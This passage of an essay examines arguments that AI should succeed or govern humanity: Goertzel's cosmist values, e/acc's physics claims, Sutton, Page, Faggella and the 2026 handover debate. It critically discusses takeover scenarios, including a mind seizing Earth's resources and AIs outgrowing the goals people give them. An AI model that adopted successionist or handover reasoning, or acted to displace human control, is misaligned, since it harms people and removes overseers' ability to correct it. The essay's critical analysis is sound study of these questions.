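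Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, tried to combine cosmism with his religion. In *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism* (Cannon, 2010), he went through the cosmist convictions one at a time and accepted most of them, since his church already teaches that people can become gods and that there are countless inhabited worlds. He was doubtful about mind uploading because Mormons regard having a body as a step towards godhood, so he preferred to speak of "enhanced" intelligence. He also expected new kinds of scarcity to replace the old ones.

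Cannon's best point, about the sixth conviction, is that if people can use technology to fulfil religion's hopeful prophecies, they can also use it to fulfil the terrible ones. Some believers think the world is supposed to end in catastrophe. He recalls the story of Jonah, in which the people of Nineveh escaped a prophecy of their destruction by changing how they behaved. Fedorov read the Last Judgment the same way. Listing fears as well as hopes would help a creed's followers see what to prevent, but Prisco and Goertzel's list includes almost nothing about that.

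### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel wanted values that would still make sense to minds very unlike ours, so none of his three basic values mentions human beings. *Joy, Growth and Choice*, a post on the blog where he drafted the book, defines growth as "the creation of new patterns, out of old ones". For Goertzel, a pattern is anything that represents something complicated more simply. The phrase "the first thousand even numbers" is a pattern in the list of those numbers because it is much shorter than the list. Growth also requires continuity, so that new patterns extend and improve the old ones. Joy is the feeling of increasing unity, as when people fall in love. A cosmos without separate individuals could still contain growth and joy, but not choice.

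Goertzel holds that what counts as simpler depends on the mind judging it. A superhuman mind might find all of human history as easy to summarise as we find a list of even numbers. Our continued existence would then add very little growth by that mind's standards, and Goertzel doesn't explain whose standards should count.

He had worked out the three values step by step in an earlier essay, *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel 2004). "Transcension" is his word for a fundamental change in life and mind through technology, whether fast or slow. He started from the view that only happiness matters, and noticed that it might favour a universe that was a single endless wave of pleasure, without thought. Adding growth ruled that out. But he saw that an AI devoted to joy and growth probably wouldn't keep the human race, because people are far from maximally happy and are "basically begging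 to be transcended". Such an AI could painlessly kill unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones. So he added choice, and called the result the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth.

Choice is therefore the only value in the system that protects humanity from being replaced by something superior. Goertzel accepts that nobody can maximise all three values at once and that in practice people have to use a weighted average. In a hypothetical case, a superhuman mind still confined to the Earth could grow much faster by taking over the land and energy that people live on. The table gives each outcome an invented score out of ten for each value.

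| | Joy | Growth | Choice | Total with equal weights | Total if choice counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People keep the Earth | 6 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| The mind takes it over | 9 | 10 | 2 | 21 | 23 |

If happiness, growth and choice count equally, the result goes against humanity's survival, but doubling the weight of choice reverses it. Goertzel gives no weights, and he writes that free choice for everyone is not "an absolute commandment". When two beings want incompatible things, he sides with the one whose choice will lead to more happiness and growth in the universe. A superhuman mind would nearly always be that one, so choice, which he added to protect weaker minds, gives way when a much stronger mind wants something they need.

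Goertzel considered giving choice priority and using joy and growth only to settle conflicts. He decided against it because people might then choose to spend eternity playing video games in private simulated worlds. That seems much better than extinction, but giving choice priority wouldn't have helped much, since joy and growth would still settle the conflicts. To protect people, he would need to treat choice as a right that nobody may override merely to increase total value. Modern moral philosophers often argue that rights limit the pursuit of total happiness in the same way.

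His strongest reply is that the universe is big enough for both growth and the preservation of old things. He argues that the two conflict only in a "full" universe, where all matter already belongs to something that somebody cares about. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a mind that could use the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving people theirs. In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the general form of this argument, pointing out that a man with $170 billion won't give you $77 just because it is an equally tiny share of his wealth.

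Yudkowsky is right that a mind that doesn't care about humans has no reason to accommodate them, even if doing so would take few of its resources. But Goertzel's mind would be designed to care a little about human choices, and that would be enough once it had the resources of the solar system. The danger would come earlier, while it had only the Earth's resources, and later if the design didn't last.

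### Whether humanity has to survive

In a chapter of the *Manifesto* titled "Does Cosmism Advocate Human Extinction?", Goertzel answers no. He concedes that joy, growth and choice could all exist without humans, but says that abolishing humans by force would seriously violate choice. He wants people to turn themselves into something more joyful, but he wouldn't force anyone who preferred to remain a "legacy human".

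However, Goertzel adds the condition that legacy humans may not diminish the joy, growth and choice of others. Someone who only wants to go on farming would meet this condition, but a Terran who votes to ban superhuman AI might not, because the ban would block a great deal of growth. So Goertzel protects the right to stay human more clearly than the right the Terrans want, which is to stop other people from building godlike AI.

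Goertzel then asks the reader to compare a static, depressing and fascist society dominated by humans with a joyful, growing and free world that has no humans in it. He thinks a Cosmist should obviously prefer the second. He adds that if humanity's survival "violently contradicted higher, broader values", those values would take precedence.

Many people who are not Cosmists might agree about those two worlds, because one of them is so dreadful. Goertzel doesn't make the harder comparison between a happy human world and an even happier one without humans, although his values seem to favour the second if nobody had to be forced out to reach it. He also doesn't explain how the humans in his example disappeared. Few people would call it a disaster if they had slowly become something else because they wanted to, but if somebody had killed them, their successors' joy would not make the killing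 right.

He thinks such a choice is extremely unlikely, because humans will be too weak compared with future minds to disturb the joy and growth of the universe. Our weakness explains why those minds needn't fear us, but if anything it gives us more reason to fear them.

Someone once asked Goertzel whether he would stop work if he knew that developing AI would directly harm a massive number of people. He replied that a path to AGI that required massive destruction was probably a bad one and that a better one could be found. His general advice about dilemmas is to "obsolete" them, by changing the technology or the point of view until they no longer arise. This can work when there is time to find an alternative, but the questioner wanted to know what he would do if there were no better path. De Garis recognised that he had no answer to that question. Goertzel had been more direct in the 2004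 essay, where he wrote that in practice he would never act against his own species.

In "The Ethics of Creating Transformative Technologies", Goertzel explains why he favors going ahead with such technologies. He says that a wise committee running the world would almost surely manage dangerous technologies very differently. But because many uncoordinated groups are developing them, often for armies, he finds a "strong (though not unassailable)" case for developing the beneficial kinds quickly, before somebody develops the harmful kinds. He mentions an extreme version of this view, that people are too unreliable to handle their own inventions and need an AI babysitter.

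The argument holds only if the people who hurry know which kind they are developing. In the same chapter Goertzel says that it is very difficult to assess the risks of technologies that don't yet exist. Elsewhere in the book he admires the speed of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worked so hard because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Those scientists were right to take the threat seriously, but the German programme had stalled long before they built the bomb, and people in a race often don't know whether their rival is still competing.

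The chapter on "Building 'Gods'" is more cautious. Goertzel calls building a god a "potentially excellent strategy" for a Cosmist, but he admits that people don't yet understand how the risk compares with the benefits, and he wants a great deal more study before anyone decides. He defines such a god as superhumanly intelligent, powerful and benevolent. This definition excludes de Garis's hostile artilects, but it doesn't guarantee that a being people actually built would be benevolent, since Goertzel also says that people can no more predict what such a being would do than a cockroach can predict an election.

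De Garis and Goertzel therefore disagree less about what is valuable than about what people may do to get it. Both rank something above the survival of the human species. De Garis gives that place to a particular kind of being and puts an enormous number on how much more it is worth. Goertzel values certain qualities more than the species, but human beings already have those qualities to some degree, so on his view killing people destroys part of what matters. He rejects both force and de Garis's idea that refusing to build gods would be a crime.

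He also takes consent more seriously. In 2004 he doubted that anyone could guarantee people would be able to go on living as they do now. He saw three ways to deal with this: lie about it, persuade people that the rewards justified the risk, or go ahead against their will. He chose persuasion, and was optimistic that it would work because people have ended up embracing nearly every new technology. But asking for consent means little unless one is prepared to accept a refusal, and he didn't say what he would do if most people remained unconvinced. Even if a majority agreed, it isn't obvious that they could consent to the deaths of those who had voted against.

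### Goertzel and de Garis in conversation

Goertzel and de Garis discussed these questions for years. *Between Ape and Artilect* (2013), a collection of Goertzel's interviews, includes one in which he questions de Garis about cyborgs and another in which de Garis questions him. In a long review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) agrees with de Garis that anyone who expects AGI to be only modestly cleverer than people has not understood how much intelligence matter could support, though he rejects de Garis's political predictions in a footnote.

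Goertzel and de Garis disagree about whether humans could remain part of such minds. De Garis objects to the Cyborgists that the human part would do almost none of the thinking. Goertzel grants that this objection has some merit, but replies that humans haven't made ants or bacteria obsolete, and that people might play an important part in launching superintelligence even if they do little of its thinking afterwards.

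Ants are a poor example here. Goertzel notes that de Garis uses them in his own talks to make the opposite point, since builders pour concrete over an anthill without a thought. Both points are true of ants, because the species has a great many anthills and survives even when all the ants in one of them are killed. A Terran who wants his children to live would not be comforted to learn that humans would probably survive somewhere.

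Goertzel writes that he hopes de Garis's "dark vision" of war "never comes to pass" but can't rule out violence. He sees some truth in Kurzweil's remark that a war between the friends and the enemies of advanced technology would be very short, because the friends would have much better weapons. By de Garis's reasoning, that prospect would encourage the Terrans to strike early.

Goertzel prefers not to take sides. *Some Cosmist Principles* (Goertzel, 2010), a list he published in January of that year, has no entry about opponents. The longer list in the book ends with a new entry, in which he advises against battles with the "enemies" of Cosmism and recommends looking for ways forward that benefit everyone, an approach he calls "We versus Us".

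### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel's longest-running argument has been with people who share most of his assumptions. He was once director of research at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky led and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In October 2010 he published an essay against what he called its "Scary Idea". In the version reproduced on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, this is the claim that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI is "highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race".

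Goertzel complained that nobody had written the argument out properly, so he reconstructed it himself. In his version, an AGI built without proof that it will stay friendly will probably improve itself very quickly. Most possible minds don't share human values, which are complicated and easy to get slightly wrong, so the AGI will probably have no wish to keep humans around. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises but doubted the premises. He agreed that AGI carried significant risks.

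His main objection was that an AGI will not be a random pick from all possible minds, because people will design it, teach it and live with it, and its descendants will develop from that start. This is a good answer to anyone who argues simply from the number of possible minds. Most arrangements of steel and glass would be useless as bridges, but that doesn't make a real bridge likely to fail, because engineers don't choose arrangements at random.

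The objection also leaves out why engineers can build good bridges. They know what makes a bridge stand, can test it, and have learned from bridges that fell down. Critics of Goertzel's essay replied that the hard part is putting anything like human values into a machine, and that most programmers underestimate how complicated those values are. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about joy, growth and choice. He says that a word like "growth" seems simple only because a human listener fills in the rest. A spreading tumour makes new patterns out of old ones, but most people would not count it as the kind of growth they want.

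Goertzel accepts that the values are complicated, but he answers that nobody needs to write them down, because an AI could absorb them from dealing with people, as children do. Today's language models give him some support, since they learn from human writing and can explain fairly well why a tumour isn't progress. But an AI could understand what people value without caring about it, as a con artist does with his victims.

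In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, opened a public exchange with Goertzel by listing their shared views. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), they agreed that involuntary death is bad, that people can improve themselves by merging with technology, and that humanity is on a risky course. Goertzel also found it almost obvious that an uncontrolled explosion of intelligence could destroy everything people value. He therefore needs a reason to think his own project would produce a controlled one, and an unproven hunch about how AIs develop is a weak reason when everyone's life depends on it.

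In the same year Goertzel proposed an "AI nanny", which would delay the Singularity until people understood it better. The idea goes back to his 2004 essay, where he imagined a steward somewhat more intelligent than people, and built to stay at that level, that would watch for anyone developing dangerous technology. He didn't find the prospect appealing, but thought it might be the best option if research showed that self-improving AI was too dangerous. He has therefore seriously considered something close to a Terran policy, enforced by a machine. In the 2015 review he argues against halting technology, partly because only a global police state could do it. He concedes that his nanny would also be a kind of police state, though he hopes a compassionate one.

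### What changed between 2004 and 2015

In the review of Bostrom, Goertzel agrees with people who warn about AI that superintelligence is possible, that it will probably come from machines that improve themselves, and that its course will be very hard for people to predict. He also agrees that a machine that starts with human-friendly goals will probably end up with others, and partly agrees that its later goals will have little to do with human values. He mostly rejects only the conclusion that such a machine would probably kill everyone.

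Goertzel accuses Bostrom of moving from "possible" to "likely" without saying why, and he is often right. Bostrom has a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" but none called "Is the default outcome utopia?". Goertzel has no numbers either, and says his optimism is an intuition he cannot prove. Wrongly trusting his intuition would do more harm than wrongly trusting Bostrom's. Even a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million deaths on average, about as many as died in the Second World War. Goertzel can reply that delay is also dangerous, because terrorists may get hold of engineered diseases that only an AGI could stop. That risk is real, but few diseases could kill everyone, and vaccines and disease surveillance would reduce the risk without an AGI.

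Goertzel also distinguishes between a person's goals for himself and his family, for humanity, and for the cosmos. He says an AGI that arrives in 2030 might save his own life, while one that arrives in 2300 almost certainly wouldn't, though the difference might matter little to humanity in the long run. He argues that the goals for humanity and for the cosmos largely coincide in practice, because nobody has the power to stop technology and so the best anyone can do is guide it sensibly.

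That follows only if slowing down is impossible. If governments could delay AGI to make it safer, Goertzel's cosmic goals would be a reason to wait, as de Garis's are, and people with personal goals would have the strongest reason to hurry.

Goertzel also argues for boldness from history. He imagines a caveman warning that farming might kill everybody, and says humanity didn't get where it is by being careful. But the first farmers worked a few valleys, and if their crops had failed, hunters elsewhere would have carried on. People could learn from their mistakes because no single mistake could affect everyone.

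Goertzel finds it absurd that a superintelligence might devote itself to something as stupid as making paperclips, a standard example among those who worry about AI. He criticises Bostrom for assuming that superintelligent minds will care about survival and power, and compares him to a dog who thinks that every higher being must want meat. But Goertzel is also guessing about what a superintelligence would want, because he judges paperclip-making stupid by human standards.

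Goertzel's change of view about AI goals matters more for human survival than anything he says against Bostrom. In 2004 he thought that a rule such as "be nice to humans" would not last as an AI rewrote itself, but that a principle as abstract as voluntary joyous growth might well last. He thought this principle suited a universe where new things keep growing out of old ones, and he proposed testing the idea on simple self-modifying programs. By 2015 he expected AGIs to leave their explicit goals behind altogether, and regarded the goals people give them as scaffolding. He called minds that keep changing what they want "open-ended intelligence", a term he borrowed from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas. He hoped that people who took part in the growth of such minds would feel part of whatever came next.

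Goertzel has not changed his mind about whether humanity's replacement would be acceptable. In 2004 he said he didn't know whether it would be best for humanity to survive, though he had a strong personal bias in favour of it. He saw some beauty in a species choosing to end itself gracefully, which he called the "Tao of Speciecide", but admitted he was being deliberately outrageous. He thought that leaving the universe a legacy of voluntary joyous growth was much more important than whether the human race continued for millions of years. His 2024 definition of a Cosmist also ranks the flourishing of intelligence above the survival of one species.

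Goertzel has also remained optimistic. In the autumn of 2025 he answered Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the essay "Why 'Everyone Dies' Gets AGI All Wrong", in which he again argued that the minds people build will grow out of human culture. But the protection he offered legacy humans in 2010 depended on the new minds valuing choice. If those minds outgrow the values people give them, they may stop valuing choice too.

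## Effective accelerationism and the defence of AI successors

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to develop as fast as possible. Giulio Prisco, who already called himself an extropian, a futurist and a cosmist, considered joining it in *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (December 2023), an issue of his Turing Church newsletter. He wrote that he had looked for reasons not to call himself an "e/acc" as well, and had found none so far. Most of the people who have defended handing the future to AI since 2022 don't call themselves cosmists, although some of them sound more like de Garis than Prisco does.

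Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, helped start the movement under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, quotes his May 2022 tweet introducing it, to which several people replied by asking what e/acc was. That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), also a pseudonym, published the movement's argument from physics as a list of points called *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. *Forbes* revealed Verdon's identity in December 2023.

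### From heat to intelligence

Verdon and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb the energy and release it as heat. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. On this view, living things copy themselves because more copies use up free energy faster. Intelligence helps because an animal that notices patterns finds food sooner than one that has to wait for evolution to adapt it. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people, and capitalism is also a form of intelligence because markets direct resources to the useful ones. Verdon and bayeslord argue that people should help this process along, following the "will of the universe" towards civilisations that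 capture energy on ever larger scales.

Most free energy lies outside the solar system, and Verdon and bayeslord think consciousness will have to move from human bodies into other materials to reach it. They therefore declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

The physics comes from a result that Gavin Crooks proved in the late 1990s. If a small system releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T as it changes, the change is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as its reverse, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A change that releases 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, and one that releases 20 kT is nearly 500 million times as likely. Wood releases heat as it burns, which is why ash doesn't turn back into wood.

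But the formula compares a change only with its own reverse, so nobody can use it to predict which of two different changes will happen. A tank of petrol, for example, can sit for years beside all the air it needs to burn. England's 2013 result about living things says that something that copies itself at a rate g and falls apart at a rate δ must produce at least k ln(g/δ) of entropy for each copy. Under this result, an organism gains nothing by producing more than the minimum.

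Even if the universe favoured entropy, civilisation would be a poor way to produce it. The Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, without any intelligence, and crushing the Sun into a black hole would multiply its entropy by more than a billion billion. Verdon and bayeslord avoid this result by changing the goal. Early in their list, matter turns free energy into entropy, but later civilisation turns free energy into "utility", which they never define.

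### Why a tendency is not a reason

Even if the physics were right, the fact that something tends to happen would be no reason to help it happen. A reader who commented on the list imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients should return to the soil. The woman would still want treatment even if the doctor were right about the soil.

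If the universe favours growth exponentially, as effective accelerationists claim, growth will happen without a movement to promote it. If a few regulators can hold it back, the tendency is weaker than they claim, and people have a choice about growth and need some other reason to choose it.

Verdon and bayeslord don't address this objection directly, but the best of their other reasons is that a society that keeps adapting will eventually outperform one that stands still. People who want to protect something do need enough wealth and power to protect it. That is a reason to grow as much as protection requires, but not to welcome a future in which the thing they were protecting has disappeared.

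They also compare loyalty to the human form with the belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. Geocentrism was a mistake about where the Earth is. A woman who rescues her own child from a river before a stranger's makes no such mistake, because she doesn't think her child is at the centre of the universe.

Verdon and bayeslord's case against regulation relies on a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. Suppose half of a population leaves 1 descendant each and the other half leaves 1.2. The average is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01. In the next generation the fitter type makes up 54.5 per cent, and the average has risen by about 0.009, which is the variance divided by the original average. Without variation, the average would not have risen. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that governments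 should not interfere with variety.

However, selection also reduces variety, because the fitter type eventually takes over. Fitness here means only leaving more copies, so a rise in fitness need not make anyone's life better. If humans and AIs are two competing types, a future in which AIs have eliminated humans would have much less variety. Someone who valued variety as much as Verdon and bayeslord say they do would have a good reason to keep humans around.

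### What Verdon says he values

The successors might also feel nothing. Verdon and bayeslord say this is no cause for worry, because consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold, and because unconscious "zombie" minds would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They give no evidence for either claim. Bacteria have thrived for more than three billion years, and as far as anyone knows they have no inner life. If consciousness uses energy and isn't needed to compete successfully, competition would tend to remove it.

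Verdon has apparently since said that he doesn't think AI would kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value, according to a second-hand report in a comment on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*. The argument is strange as a forecast, since things of value are destroyed all the time, but it does give a reason to care about the future that most people would recognise. It also makes the thermodynamics irrelevant, because if consciousness is what matters, people should want civilisation to use more energy only when that leads to more or better experiences. They should also want good evidence that AIs have experiences before handing them anything.

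After *Forbes* named him, Verdon also described e/acc as a framework that other people could "fork", as programmers copy and alter each other's code. Prisco liked this and mentioned that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had already proposed a fork called d/acc. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed Verdon, presented the movement as a response to people who spread distrust of technology. Many supporters probably joined for that reason. Someone can add "e/acc" to a profile because they dislike regulation and want more nuclear power, without having an opinion on whether AI should replace humanity.

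In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen listed Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints" and wrote that preventable deaths caused by slowing AI down were "a form of murder". De Garis makes a similar accusation with the word "deicide", but Andreessen's victims are human patients whom AI could have saved. A Terran could accept Andreessen's reasoning and reply that extinction would kill more people.

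The 2022 list is closer to de Garis's position than the movement it inspired is. Verdon and bayeslord share his indifference to biology and his belief that humanity is a stage in something larger. But de Garis says artilects may exterminate us and we should build them anyway, while Verdon and bayeslord offer reasons not to worry. They also don't say how many human lives a superior mind would be worth. The list describes Verdon as a "post-humanist" and doesn't use the word "cosmist".

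Effective accelerationists credit the British philosopher Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land's own view was much bleaker. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), a hostile summary of an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, describes him as treating capitalism as the means to human extinction and the creation of an artificial superintelligence. Lê thinks this is very different from what today's accelerationists want. He says the original aim was to cure people of the belief that the universe revolves around them, by reminding them that they will die and that none of their ideals will survive. Knowing this may be a reason for modesty, but it doesn't make it any better for everyone to die at once.

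### Richard Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton is the most eminent scientist to defend AI successors. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning. He gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023, and in September 2025 he set out the argument in four steps on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast:

1. No government or organisation represents humanity as a whole, and people don't agree about how the world should be run.
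2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

Sutton concluded that AI or AI-augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. His reason is that nobody is in charge who could stop this succession, whereas de Garis based his forecast on the momentum of companies and armies.

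The first step is true, but countries can agree on one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which has phased out nearly all of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. That was an easier case, because industry soon found substitutes, and there is no obvious substitute for a superintelligence. The fourth step is doubtful within our own species. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb, for example, worked for politicians who were less clever than they were. The step is more convincing where the gap is as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees, provided that the cleverer beings want power. If each of the four steps independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 66 per cent. That is high enough to take succession seriously, but far from inevitable.

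Sutton's other premise is that AIs would be humanity's offspring, an idea he shares with Hans Moravec. He told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as their children and take pride in them, or to view them with horror. *The Wall Street Journal* quoted him in October 2025 asking whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

Nobody should have such a button for a child, because a child is already a person. Most parents also decide only for their own family. A couple who knew that their baby had a one in ten chance of killing everyone in their town would need to ask the town. And if people can choose whether to see AIs as their children, they can't use that choice to predict how the AIs will behave. Human children tend to care about their parents because of inherited traits and because they grow up depending on them, and an AI might have neither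 the traits nor the dependence.

Language models at least learn from what people have written. Sutton told Patel that such models only imitate people, whereas an intelligent system should learn from its own experience. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that in July 2026 Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company, Keen, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. If he succeeds, his machine will take much less from human culture than today's AI systems do, so there will be less reason to call it our offspring.

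Sutton, who calls his subject succession rather than cosmism, comes closer to de Garis than Verdon does because he has considered the worst case. He told the *Journal* that he could imagine people no longer being the most interesting part of the universe, and that their disappearance might be acceptable if they were holding the universe back. This is a form of de Garis's permission claim, but it depends on a condition that nobody knows how to test. Sutton doesn't say how many people a successor is worth, and he would prefer the change to be voluntary.

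The policy writer Dean Ball makes much the same forecast as Sutton but treats it as something to avoid. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that Ball adapted from a lecture at Harvard and published as his own opinion, describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture goods better than people can. Its human managers only slow it down, so they have a strong incentive to give up control. If the same thing happens throughout the economy, markets may come to serve machines more than people. Ball complains that people in the industry expect this outcome without saying so.

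### Larry Page and the "speciesist"

Larry Page, who co-founded Google, is the most powerful person said to hold this view. He reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for worrying about what AI would do to humans.

The main witness to the argument between Larry Page and Elon Musk is the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard it at a party and described it in *Life 3.0* (2017). According to Tegmark, Page said digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Musk kept asking why he was so confident that it wouldn't destroy everything people care about, and Page accused him of treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon instead of carbon. Musk has told the story many times, and Walter Isaacson's biography of him and *The New York Times* both carried versions in 2023. Page doesn't seem to have publicly given his own account.

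The sources disagree about the date of the argument. Isaacson gives 2013 and the *Times* gives 2015. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which quotes the *Wall Street Journal* essay, gives 2017, probably because Tegmark's book came out that year. Musk and Tegmark were both present and agree that Page made the accusation, so he almost certainly did. Neither is neutral, however, because Musk later founded a rival to Google's AI laboratory, and Tegmark helped to start a non-profit to which Musk had given ten million dollars.

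The two versions also differ on the most important point, which is whether Page would accept human extinction. In Tegmark's version, Page was almost certain that things would turn out well if people let digital minds be free. In the version that Musk's lawyers put into his 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk warned that machines might make humanity extinct, and Page answered that this would merely be the next stage of evolution. Page is an optimist about what AI will do in Tegmark's version, but he agrees with de Garis in the lawsuit's. Tegmark's version is more trustworthy because he published it before Musk had a lawsuit to win, and it doesn't show that Page would accept human extinction.

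The accusation of speciesism is also weak. The philosopher Peter Singer, who made the word famous in the 1970s, used it for ignoring an animal's suffering because the animal isn't human. It applies only to beings that can suffer or enjoy themselves, and neither man could have known whether digital minds would. Even if they did, equal concern for them would be a reason not to mistreat them, but we could avoid prejudice against them without letting them take our place.

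Musk has become more relaxed about the idea. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as saying that superintelligence reaching other stars would be a "great success condition" for humanity as its "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the operating system.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, accepts humanity's replacement only by a "worthy successor", which he defines as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, decide the future of life. At a symposium he held in San Francisco in 2025, he said such a successor would have to be conscious and "autopoietic", meaning able to maintain itself and keep developing.

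He also thinks the current race to build AI is reckless, and that humanity may not be ready for what it is building. The NonZero Newsletter (2026) published an outline of his January 2026 conversation with the journalist Robert Wright, which includes a segment on successions to avoid. De Garis would build artilects even though nobody can know what they will be like. Faggella thinks this ignorance is a reason to hold back, so for now he would agree with many Terrans about what to do.

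Faggella's conditions are hard to apply, since nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine. They may also leave out what most people would consider essential, because a conscious mind that kept growing could be cruel or miserable. He relies on Spinoza's idea of *potentia*, the powers by which a living thing keeps itself going, and thinks most of what is valuable in the universe is still undiscovered. Even if that is true, people might discover some of it, and a successor that eliminated them would prevent that.

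Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, interprets Faggella as saying that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to believe something similar. He still thinks there is no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines, but this is only a view about what machines could do, and he no longer accepts that they should replace humans.

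Of the writers in this group, Faggella comes closest to the cosmist name. He calls his view "axiological cosmism", meaning that the purpose of ethics is to expand what is possible and valuable in the universe, not just to serve human needs. This is close to Goertzel's definition of a Cosmist, but Faggella is not a Cosmist in de Garis's sense, because he wouldn't accept the risk of an unworthy successor.

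### The argument over successionists

Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (28 May 2026) opens at an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that he wanted AI to be a tool that lets people flourish, which Samuel points out would be a normal thing to say almost anywhere else. She calls for a new humanism before the "AI successionists" win. She defines them as people who believe that AIs could become our moral superiors, and that it would therefore be wrong to restrain them or even to align them with human values.

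De Garis doesn't quite fit this description, because he claims only that artilects would be more powerful and intelligent than us. A successionist who expects AIs to be morally superior can at least say that our successors would have good reasons for whatever they did to us.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who helped to coin the acronym TESCREAL, objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that Samuel's term is too narrow. Torres argues that most of Silicon Valley's futurists also want posthumans to take over, but want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, whereas AI successionists would build the new minds from scratch. Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionists" and thinks it is delusional to hope that ordinary humans and posthumans will live side by side, because posthumans would have no use for us and would want our resources.

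Torres is right that replacement by enhanced humans could be as bad for everyone else as replacement by machines. But it is unfair to call someone a pro-extinctionist because of a consequence they don't expect or want. By the same reasoning, everyone who likes cars supports road deaths. Torres applies the argument to Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, while admitting that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out.

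Other critics try to explain why successionism appeals to people who build AI. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people who feel the tension of working on something that might be disastrous will be drawn to any story in which they are heroes on the right side of history. Successionism is one such story, though it is less common than "it's better if the good guys develop AGI". Its spread among AI developers would therefore be poor evidence that it is right, though this doesn't show that it is false.

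Some defenders have no grand theory. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, another LessWrong essay, rejected the idea of maximising entropy or intelligence, but could imagine people coming to admire a particular AI for being compassionate and poetic, and wanting more of the world to be like it. This kind of admiration seems more likely to make successionism popular than arguments from thermodynamics, because people would be judging the AI by its character, as they judge each other. They would have to be sure, though, that the character was real.

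By the autumn of 2026 the public argument had moved on to "handover", the idea that humanity should survive but let a benevolent AI decide its future. Teslo heard an engineer at a large AI laboratory say that this was the only outcome he could foresee, though not the one he preferred. In late November, Axios reported that rival executives were criticising a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei replied that turning over governance to AI was a "terrible idea". In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz found this consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders support the opposite conclusion. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny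 Conception of Democracy* mentions an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also rejected a handover in November.

Handing control to AI is a different proposal from replacing humans with it. Supporters of handover want an AI that looks after people, like the loving machines Bill Hibbard proposed, and most would regard human extinction as the worst possible failure. A Terran might still refuse, since people could not take back control if the AI turned out to be less kind than it had seemed.

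### How many people accept replacement

No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers or the public whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The *Journal* called it a "niche position", and Teslo doesn't think it is common even in San Francisco. Andrew Critch, who works on AI risk, has said from memory that more than 5 per cent of the AI professionals with whom he had discussed human extinction thought it morally acceptable, and that about another 5 per cent thought it would be good. Williams reports Teslo's higher estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, but this is also an impression, and it concerns a future in which people survive.

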